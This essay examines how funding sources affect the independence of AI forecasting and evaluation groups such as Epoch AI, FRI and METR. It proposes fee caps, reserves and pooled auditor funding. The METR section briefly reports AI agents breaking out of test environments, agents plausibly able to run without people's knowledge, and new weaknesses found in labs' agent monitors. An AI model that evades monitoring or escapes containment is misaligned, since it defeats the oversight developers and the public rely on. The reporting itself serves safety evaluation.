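Sevilla then made things worse by explaining his own opinions. He supported developing AI faster, opposed export controls, and was not very worried about a violent takeover by machines. He did worry about concentration of power and people gradually losing control, and put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humanity at 15%. He wouldn't accept a delay of 100 years even to cut that risk to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He also said he had become more sceptical of AI risk as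 he learned more about it, and that his views weren't Epoch AI's.

One critic asked whether an organisation whose views had changed should return unspent donations. In February 2023, Epoch AI was raising money to cover its work until September 2025, so it could have been spending gifts from people who expected it to stay worried about AI. The critic compared Epoch AI to a progressive advocacy group that becomes moderate and keeps its progressive donors' money, but conceded that Epoch AI's donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for.

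This objection concerns the purpose of general support. A forecasting group that must return its money when the evidence changes its director's mind isn't free to follow the evidence. Donors fund an advocacy group to promote a position, so they can reasonably complain if it abandons that position, but a group that promises accurate measurements breaks its promise only if the measurements get worse. Epoch AI later said that it is neutral on whether faster AI would be good for society. It also noted that another of its founders had left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

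The dispute also showed that researchers' own career plans can influence them, separately from any grants or fees. Someone at a nonprofit who hopes to start or join an AI company may begin to see the world as its investors do. General support doesn't prevent this. Epoch AI says it may negotiate a fair price if departing staff want to make money from work they did there, which protects its property but doesn't keep their plans from influencing its forecasts.

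### The grants that followed

Coefficient Giving kept funding Epoch AI after the dispute. It made an $8.5 million grant in April 2025, but Epoch AI gives only the month, so the donor may have approved it before the Mechanize announcement. The three grants of 2026 are better evidence. They include a record $22.7 million of general support in October, about eighteen months after the dispute, by which time Coefficient Giving had had plenty of time to read Sevilla's opinions.

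FRI published an equally awkward result. Its superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which one critic in the donor's circle has called ludicrous. Open Philanthropy nevertheless cited the 2022 tournament behind that estimate when it invited proposals for better AI benchmarks. It also funded a project that brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk, and in 2025 it gave FRI its largest grant. These decisions suggest that Open Philanthropy did not want only alarming forecasts.

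Renewed grants are some evidence that the donor tolerates dissent, but they don't prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an intolerant donor would have been to renew them too. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the donor is equally likely to tolerate dissent or punish it, and that a tolerant donor would renew the grant 95% of the time.

| Chance that an intolerant donor would renew anyway | Outsider's confidence that the donor is tolerant, after a renewal |
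|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 60% | 61% |

Coefficient Giving relies on Epoch AI's figures for its own planning and could not easily get them elsewhere. This gives Epoch AI some protection, because Coefficient Giving might have kept funding it even if it had resented Sevilla's opinions. The last row is therefore more realistic than the first.

The renewals also provide no evidence about work that never appeared. A researcher who expects a conclusion to cause trouble may drop the question before writing anything. There is then no draft to compare with a published version, and the donor may never know that its opinion mattered. Forecasting has no register of dropped questions, whereas medical researchers can sometimes find unpublished trials in registries.

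Sevilla was also speaking for himself when he expressed his doubts. Epoch AI lets its staff recommend policies but doesn't do so as an organisation, which makes it easier for people who disagree with each other to trust its data. In a testimonial that Epoch AI published, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said that federal policy circles in Washington don't see its reasoning as motivated. But because Epoch AI doesn't recommend policies, it seldom has to contradict its donor on anything the donor is campaigning for. A harder test of its independence would be a study that found that a large share of Coefficient Giving's AI grants had achieved nothing.

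FRI's later findings have been easier for the donor to accept. FRI's chief executive says he has been underwhelmed by superforecasters and ordinary experts because they so often underestimate AI progress, and Berger's letter cites that record as a reason to take short timelines more seriously. FRI now plans to recruit more forecasters who expect AI to transform society. The evidence so far justifies this plan, which would make the comparison between the two schools of thought fairer. It would also move FRI's panels closer to its funders' opinions, and outsiders cannot tell how much each of these reasons influenced the decision.

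### Defending forecasting in front of its donors

The post that urged effective altruists to stop funding forecasting appeared soon after the Forecasting Fund closed. Its author had topped the rankings on Manifold, a prediction market site, for about a year. Because of the post, FRI had to defend itself in public before many of the people whose opinion of it affects its income.

The critic argued that forecasters had started with a tool and then looked for a problem to solve with it. Donors who back long shots must give up on the ones that fail, the critic said, and forecasting had achieved little compared with the hens freed from cages or the roughly 200,000 lives saved by malaria charities. If forecasts were valuable, donors would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions, but much of the money had gone to platforms and software. The critic suspected that forecasting survived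 because effective altruists enjoyed it.

FRI's chief executive replied that the comparison was unfair. He said nobody expects a think tank or a public database to show how many lives it saved, because its benefits are spread among many users. He argued that donors and governments spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so spending a tiny fraction of that on better estimates could easily be worthwhile. He also expected AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. He admitted that FRI's impact had fallen well short of what he had hoped, and was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future.

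The critic answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the chief executive was wrong, and he had declared his interest in his first lines. The community is small, and others in the discussion also had a stake in its funding. One commenter disclosed a pending job application at FRI, and another runs a similar prediction platform.

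One reader observed that the reply would be nearly empty without its arguments about AI, and that FRI should therefore compete with every other use of AI safety funds. The chief executive largely agreed. His answer was honest, since FRI mostly studies AI, but it also shows how philanthropy can shape a group's agenda. While a group that sells its work has to show that clients keep buying, FRI has to show that its work serves the cause its donors care about, and each successful argument gives it another reason to concentrate on that cause.

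A donor who wants proof that a group's work is useful may also encourage the group to seek influence. FRI now has targets for getting prominent publications to cite it more often. Citations are a reasonable measure of whether anyone uses public research, but pursuing them also gives a group an incentive to publish striking numbers, whether a client or a foundation funds it.

### What foundations do to newsrooms

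Nonprofit news organisations have received foundation money for longer than AI forecasting groups have. For a 2019 study, Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed foundation staff and the journalists they supported in international news. The foundations didn't directly try to influence what the journalists wrote, but their money still changed the work. Journalists took on more tasks outside reporting, and had reason to write longer stories that covered themes the foundations cared about and could show an impact.

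In the terms used for forecasting groups, the study found an agenda effect but no obvious conclusion effect. It relied largely on self-reports, and neither foundations nor reporters have much reason to admit to slanting a story, so it can't rule out subtler effects on conclusions. But the finding matches FRI's experience fairly closely. FRI's main donor has tolerated unwelcome estimates, while the donor's decisions about which programmes to keep have made AI the safest subject to work on.

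The same kind of money now pays for journalism about AI. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was funding coverage of the technology. Reporters are among the few outsiders who examine forecasting groups' work, and a press report described FRI's panel on the origin of Covid-19. If donors with similar concerns supported both forecasters and journalists, each group might be slower to question their shared assumptions, even if no donor interfered with any article.

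### METR lives on donations

METR measures what AI systems can do and whether their developers are likely to lose control of them. Its best-known result is that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, a stricter rule than Transluce's. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help, so it isn't funded entirely by donations.

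METR's *Why donate?* says that having a wide range of independent donors helps keep its evaluations trustworthy. It names the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute among them. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported about $17 million from a group of donors that TED brings together. According to METR's *Updates*, by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about fourteen times what Epoch AI spent in 2025.

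So a group can refuse the industry's money and still grow very large. But few forecasting groups could copy METR. Its research addresses the danger that worries AI safety donors most, in a year when AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked another company. A group that forecast AI's effects on rural employment would have fewer foundations to ask. Some of METR's donors share a concern about catastrophic risk, and its funding page doesn't show how much each donor gives, so readers can't calculate how concentrated its income is.

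As worded, METR's ban on gifts from employees of the leading AI companies does not cover the companies' shareholders, whose fortunes may depend just as much on AI. It may also allow an employee's money to reach METR through a pooled fund, if the fund's managers choose METR themselves. These are small gaps in an unusually strict rule, but they will matter more as AI companies' stock-market listings make their employees major donors.

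METR relies on AI companies for significant amounts of free use of their models, and some of its most important work requires access that nobody can buy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information. A company that disliked the results could refuse next time, and donations could not replace that access.

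So far, METR has published results that these companies might have preferred to avoid. The study concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without people's knowledge. In March and October 2026, METR also reported that its staff had found new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Both companies had cooperated with the tests, perhaps because finding a weakness helps them fix it. As with Epoch AI's donor, continued access after bad news is encouraging but limited evidence of independence, because a company may gain credibility from giving a respected critic access.

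METR's findings do not always favour the view that AI is advancing quickly. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A donor who believed in rapid progress or a company selling the tools might have preferred a different result.

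## What mix of funding would best protect credibility?

A forecasting group's credibility would be safest with many donors who want different things, each providing no more than about a fifth of its income. Capped client fees can help, but they protect public research less than their share of income suggests. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) are far from this mix. Until they find more donors, a large reserve would probably protect their independence better than extra clients would.

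### Four ways to raise $10 million

Imagine a group with an income of $10 million a year. It could raise the money in any of these ways:

| Mix | Donors | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| One main donor | One gives $9.5 million, five give $100,000 each | None |
| Many donors | One gives $2 million, four give $1 million each, eight give $500,000 each | None |
| Half from AI companies | One gives $1.5 million, three give $1 million each, one gives $500,000 | One AI company pays $2 million, three pay $1 million each |
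| Capped fees | One gives $2 million, one $1.5 million, two give $1 million each, three give $500,000 each | Two investors, two governments and two AI companies pay $500,000 each |

To find the largest bloc, suppose AI companies and their investors all want the same answer. Suppose also that half of the donations in every mix but the first come from people who share one view of AI risk. The real overlap could be smaller or larger.

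| Mix | Largest payer | Largest bloc | Effective number of payers, ignoring blocs | Effective number, counting blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One main donor | 95% | 95% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Many donors | 20% | 50% (donors) | 10 | 3.6 |
| Half from AI companies | 20% | 50% (AI companies) | 8 | 3.0 |
| Capped fees | 20% | 35% (donors) | 9.5 | 5.1 |

The last three mixes look similar until we count blocs, and then capped fees do best. But these figures count a dollar of fees the same as a dollar of grants, although most of a fee pays for serving the client. If the group keeps 20% of its fees as profit, it has $10 million for public research with many donors, $7.6 million with capped fees, and $6 million if half its income comes from AI companies.

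This removes most of the advantage of capped fees. The donors who agree with each other supply $3.5 million of the $7.6 million spent on public research, or 46%, compared with 50% in the many-donor mix. So a group that can raise its whole budget from many donors should probably do so. Capped fees are a good second choice for a group that can't find enough donors, or that learns a lot from its clients.

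The mixes differ more in what happens when the largest payer objects to a finding. If the group had $5 million in reserve and one main donor, the reserve would last just over six months after the donor left. The donor wouldn't have to threaten anyone, because the staff would already know this.

In the many-donor mix, the same reserve would replace the largest donor's $2 million a year for two and a half years. But other donors who share that donor's views might leave too, bringing the total loss to $5 million a year and using up the reserve in one year.

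If the largest payer is an AI company and it leaves, public research loses only $400,000 in profit, though the group may have to lay off people it hired for the client's work. The company can also withdraw access to its models. A finding that embarrasses the company may please its competitors, but a finding that harms the whole industry could cost the group half its income.

With capped fees, the group could lose at most $500,000 by offending one AI company and $1 million by offending both. It would still depend most on its largest donor.

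### The accountants' 15% rule

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so auditors face much the same conflict as a group that evaluates AI models for their developers. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) sets a numerical threshold for how much an auditor can depend on one client before the auditor has to act.

The current text, in IESBA's *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), is strictest about clients in which the public has a large stake, such as listed companies. If one of these clients provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues its opinion. It must get this review if doing so would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. It must also tell the people who oversee the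 client's management that it depends on the client for this share of its fees.

After five consecutive years above 15%, the firm must stop auditing the client. It may stay only if a regulator or professional body agrees that this is in the public interest, for example because no other firm could do the work. If it stays, an outside accountant must review each year's audit. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five consecutive years. The firm must then arrange an outside review if that would reduce the threat enough, but the rule sets no deadline for giving up the client.

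An auditor's independence can be at risk even when a client provides less than 15% of the firm's fees. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), the source of the current wording, treats any fee that an auditor negotiates with its client as a threat to independence. The rules also identify a threat when a client provides little of the firm's revenue but much of one partner's or office's.

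The 15% threshold needs adjusting for forecasting groups, because they mostly depend much less on fees than audit firms do. Epoch AI's fees for 2024 and 2025 came to an estimated $3.5 million out of $17.7 million raised. If OpenAI paid half of those fees, it supplied only 10% of Epoch AI's income. A careful group would track a client's share of both income and fees. The share of income is the better guide to whether the group could survive losing the client, while the share of fees better reflects the pressure on staff who do client work.

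The threshold also applies to each client separately, so it doesn't limit the combined share from clients in the same industry. In Reuter and Zitzewitz's study of financial publications, the three magazines that favoured their advertisers got between 15% and 28% of their advertising revenue from the mutual fund industry as a whole. No single company needed to reach 15%. A forecasting group that adopts the threshold should therefore apply it to all AI companies combined, and might sensibly choose a lower one.

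Only part of the rule makes sense for donors. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money Epoch AI raised in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI isn't auditing Coefficient Giving, so it would have no reason to "resign". An outside review would still be useful when a study could show Coefficient Giving's strategy to be right or wrong. Someone with no connection to Coefficient Giving could check the analysis before Epoch AI published it.

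### The American public support test

American tax law has a test for how far a charity depends on a few donors. According to *Getting Donor-Advised Funds Regulation Right* (Leff, 2026), Congress worried in 1969 about donors having too much control over charities. It used a "public support test" to separate most public charities from private foundations, which face stricter rules on matters such as doing business with their donors.

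To pass the current public support test in the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), a charity must get at least a third of its support over five years from the general public, governments or other public charities. Gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A charity that falls short can still pass with 10% public support if other facts show that it has, or seriously seeks, public backing.

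To show how lenient this test is, Leff describes a charity that receives $1 million. One donor could give $686,000, of which only $20,000 would count as public support. If the other $314,000 came from small donors, the charity would have $334,000 of public support and would pass.

The many-donor mix would do worse on this test. Each of its 13 donors gives more than 2%, so if they are all individuals or private foundations, public support is 13 × 2% = 26%, which is below a third. Yet its effective number of payers is 10, compared with about two for Leff's charity. The test measures whether a charity has a broad public following. That is reasonable for tax law, but it doesn't show whether a research group could risk offending its largest donor, so neither the one-third figure nor the 2% figure is a good target for a forecasting group.

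The test also has a large loophole for donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The charity almost always follows the recommendation. Money from these accounts counts in full because it is treated as a grant from a public charity, so a group with a single donor can show 100% public support. Epoch AI lists three gifts, worth $1.1 million in total, as coming through these funds. All of that money would apparently count as public support, although it came from only three people.

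In 2017 the US Treasury and the IRS proposed treating such gifts as coming from the original donor, and all anonymous ones as coming from one person. Forecasting groups could do both in their own accounts. They could also copy the five-year window, which would stop one very large grant from distorting a year's figures. The IRS already combines gifts from a donor, certain relatives and the organisations they control, which amounts to counting a bloc as one payer.

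The test will soon matter to FRI for tax reasons. A charity doesn't have to pass it in its first five tax years. FRI's first return covered 2022, so it will probably first need to pass on its return for 2027.

### Which payers to accept, and for what

A cap on fees limits how much a group depends on a client, but it doesn't restrict what the client can pay for, so the group also needs rules about the work itself.

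| Payer | Suitable work | Work to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Tools, methods, audits of a benchmark's data, and tests that other groups can repeat | Forecasts of the industry's growth, AI's benefits or the effects of regulation |
| Investors | Private advice for their own decisions | Reports they will show to others, and early sight of findings that could move prices |
| Governments | Public data, and forecasts before a decision | Support for a policy they have already announced |

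AI companies are the hardest funders to set a rule for. METR takes no money from them, which is the safest rule for a group that mainly judges whether their models are dangerous. A forecasting group with the same rule would have to turn down useful and fairly harmless work, such as the method for combining benchmarks that Google DeepMind commissioned. If a company pays for a test of its own model, the contract should let the group publish any result and give competitors the same access to the test. FrontierMath's first contract did not provide for equal access.

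Forecasts that an AI company can use in public debate are riskier because no one can rerun them. If such a forecast were slanted, a careful group's name would make it more persuasive. This weakens the argument for accepting the work, which is that the company might otherwise hire someone less careful.

A forecasting group may privately advise even an investor that already holds a large position in AI, as long as the investor won't use the work to attract other people's money. If the group learns something important for the public while advising a fund, it should be free to publish its own analysis soon afterwards.

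Governments are attractive payers because many want data that everyone can use. The IRS treats a government's payment as a fee if it mainly serves the paying agency's own immediate needs, and as a contribution if it mainly benefits the public, whatever the agreement calls it. A forecasting group could apply the same test to all its payers. Sentinel Bio's money for a public database would then count as a contribution, and its money for private advice as a fee.

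### Paying through a pool

A company that wants its model tested could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the tester. IESBA's code goes a small way towards this. It says that having an independent third party, such as a regulator, set the fee can affect how seriously a client threatens its auditor's independence, but it still lets the client choose the auditor. In Gujarat, researchers assigned auditors at random, a central pool paid them, and engineers rechecked some of their readings. Far fewer audits were false under this arrangement.

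Each AI company could pay a fixed sum for several years, perhaps in proportion to the computing power it uses. An independent board would choose an evaluator for each model, and the company would have to give that evaluator adequate access. A second evaluator would repeat some of the tests, and the board would publish the results on a date set in advance.

Suppose six companies each pay $5 million a year into such a pool, and a group with an income of $10 million receives $1.5 million from it. Each company then supplies 2.5% of the group's income, and none can withdraw its share after a bad result. But the pool as a whole supplies 15%, and if the companies appoint its board, they can act together through it. The group would then have gained a large new funder with an interest in its forecasts.

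A company that dislikes its results from a voluntary pool can also refuse to join the next one, and others may follow if it seems to gain an advantage. A legal duty to pay would solve this. Choosing groups at random would also work poorly at first, because few have the skills to test the most capable models, and companies have good reason to limit how many outsiders learn how their models can be misused.

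A pool is best suited to funding evaluations of particular models. It helps less with forecasting, where the main problem is often that nobody wants to pay for a question. A board could set aside some money for open research on topics such as AI's effects on workers, but only if its rules allowed it to spend the companies' money on questions the companies hadn't asked.

### The auditors six AI companies agreed to hire

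The most important test of how to pay AI auditors is about to begin, and it doesn't use pooled funding. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

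Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. This may work better for AI, because the companies want public confidence and journalists will watch the results closely. But a company can still choose a lenient auditor.

The accountants' rule would be hard for a specialist AI auditor to meet. If the auditor worked only for these six companies and each paid the same, each would provide 16.7% of its fees, above the 15% threshold. It would need at least seven equal clients, or other work. A large accounting firm could easily stay below the threshold but might know less about AI. Epoch AI or FRI could also stay below it if their grants counted toward the total, but either group would then be forecasting the progress of a company that paid it to judge safety. They would do better to leave this work to others or accept it only through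 a pool.

The White House is considering whether to make the voluntary accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which includes a subtitle on independent verification. According to EY (2026), the bill would require third-party audits of the developers of the most advanced models.

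Compulsory audits would make a lasting pool possible, since no company could opt out. But if companies still chose their auditors, the requirement might make matters worse, because some would only want to pass as cheaply as possible.

Several proposals for AI auditing would forbid pay that depends on the findings. Accountants already have this rule, which covers both direct and indirect arrangements. The six companies could adopt it immediately and publish what they pay and what share of the auditor's income that is.

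### Safeguards that help with any mix

A reserve gives a group time to replace a payer it has offended. If a payer supplies a share s of a yearly budget B, and the group wants t years to find a replacement without cutting its work, it needs:

Reserve = s × B × t

A group with a $10 million budget that gets 95% of its funding from one donor needs $19 million to protect itself against losing its largest funder for two years. Under each of the other three mixes, it needs $4 million. Protection is therefore expensive for a group that depends on one donor, though a generous donor can pay for it.

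FRI's reserve is smaller than it once looked. At the end of 2023 it had $4.15 million in net assets without donor restrictions, enough for 2.9 years at that year's rate of spending. Much of that was an earlier grant it hadn't yet spent. A year later its unrestricted assets were about $2.3 million, or one year's spending.

A reserve should also keep its value when donors and clients are in trouble. The AI stocks that Epoch AI owns would not, because a crash in the industry would hurt its donors and clients too. If half of a one-year reserve were in AI stocks and they fell by 80%, about seven months' money would be left. Government bonds would be safer and would remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning AI stocks.

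Multi-year general support gives similar protection, at least in its early years. Good Ventures records FRI's $10.08 million as two grants over three years, or $3.36 million a year. FRI has much more to fear in the last year of such an award than in the first. A donor could avoid this by adding a new year to the grant every year, so the group always had at least two years' money promised. Promising a year's notice before ending support would give weaker protection. Donors lose some flexibility this way and may support poor work for longer, so they might reasonably reserve the right to stop after fraud or a serious failure of quality.

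Publishing each payer's share of income costs very little. A group could name every payer that supplies 5% or more, and give the share in bands (5–15%, 15–30% and so on) to keep contract prices private. It should add a payer's grants and fees together, because donors in this field are also customers. Metaculus, for example, lists a 2025 report on the outlook for American research agencies as a partnership with Coefficient Giving, which has also given it grants. The list should also include free model access, with an estimate of its value. Readers could then work out the largest share and the blocs.

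Disclosure lets readers decide how sceptical to be, but it doesn't show whether a forecast is slanted. A group can check for slant by scoring its forecasts, if it makes enough short-range ones and asks outsiders to judge how they turned out. It should score paid and unpaid forecasts separately, to see whether the paid ones are wrong more often in the client's favour.

This is difficult because it takes so many forecasts. Suppose the paid forecasts are ten percentage points too favourable to clients, on events with about a 50% chance. A group would need nearly 400 resolved forecasts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. FRI's 2022 tournament had only 38 resolved questions by 2025. A platform as large as Metaculus might reach that number within a few years, but a small group would have to pool its results with those of other groups.

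### What Epoch AI and FRI would have to change

With spending of $5 million in 2025, Epoch AI was closer to the capped-fee mix than its dependence on Coefficient Giving suggests. The mix would have meant $1 million from its largest donor, $2.5 million from other donors and $1.5 million in fees. Its fees averaged perhaps $1.75 million a year in 2024 and 2025. Its other listed donors gave $1.4 million in 2025, so it would have needed about $1.1 million more from them.

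But AI companies could supply only $500,000 of the fees, and they probably pay Epoch AI more than that now. Epoch AI would have to replace some of its work for them with work for governments and investors. It would also have to use much less of Coefficient Giving's money for running costs, and so give up much of the growth it makes possible. On a $10 million budget, Epoch AI would need $5 million a year from other donors, about three and a half times what they gave in 2025.

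Epoch AI has an easier way to become more independent. The $22.7 million it received in October 2026 is general support. If Epoch AI put $7.2 million of it, less than a third, into a reserve, it could replace two years of funding from a donor that supplies 72% of a $5 million budget. On a $10 million budget, the reserve would have to be $14.4 million. Coefficient Giving might prefer the money to be spent on research, but a donor that wants trustworthy forecasts should be willing to fund a reserve that leaves its grantee free to disagree with it.

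Epoch AI could also publish what share of its funding comes from each payer, cap fees from AI companies, and move its reserve out of AI stocks. None of these steps would require a new donor. Adding board members with no past or present link to Coefficient Giving would also help.

FRI has further to go in diversifying its donors. It would need another $3.4 million a year from other sources to reduce Coefficient Giving's share of its income to half without shrinking. Its other donors seem to have given about $270,000 a year from 2022 to 2024. FRI's current award runs until early 2028, so it would be wise to ask for a decision on renewal by early 2027. Before then, it could list its funders and clients and post its tax returns on its website.

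FRI might also charge some of the governments it advises. Charging for forecasts that a government agency would publish could add a second substantial payer and make FRI's influence easier to check. Confidential advice could also be sold, but charging for it would make FRI's existing secrecy harder to justify.

The field has enough philanthropic money for both FRI and Epoch AI to have more donors. METR names more than a dozen sources, including the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and the German pooled fund Effektiv Spenden. Epoch AI already receives money from two others on METR's list, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But FRI and Epoch AI may find it harder than METR to raise money, because measuring dangers appeals more directly to these donors than forecasting does.

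There may not be enough independent donors, because many of them rely on the same advisers. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million and noted that Longview and Coefficient Giving had endorsed the group and were recommending it to donors in their networks. A forecasting group that raised money this way might gain twenty donors but still depend on two organisations' recommendations for most of them. Open Philanthropy has also supported Metaculus and two smaller forecasting ventures, Mantic and Sage, so groups that might check each other's work share a donor.

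Clients are easier to find, because investors will pay for good information about AI and governments need more of it each year. But it is hard to persuade them to pay for work that everyone can read. To fund that work, both groups need donors from outside the usual networks, such as science foundations, national research agencies and people who made their money in other industries.
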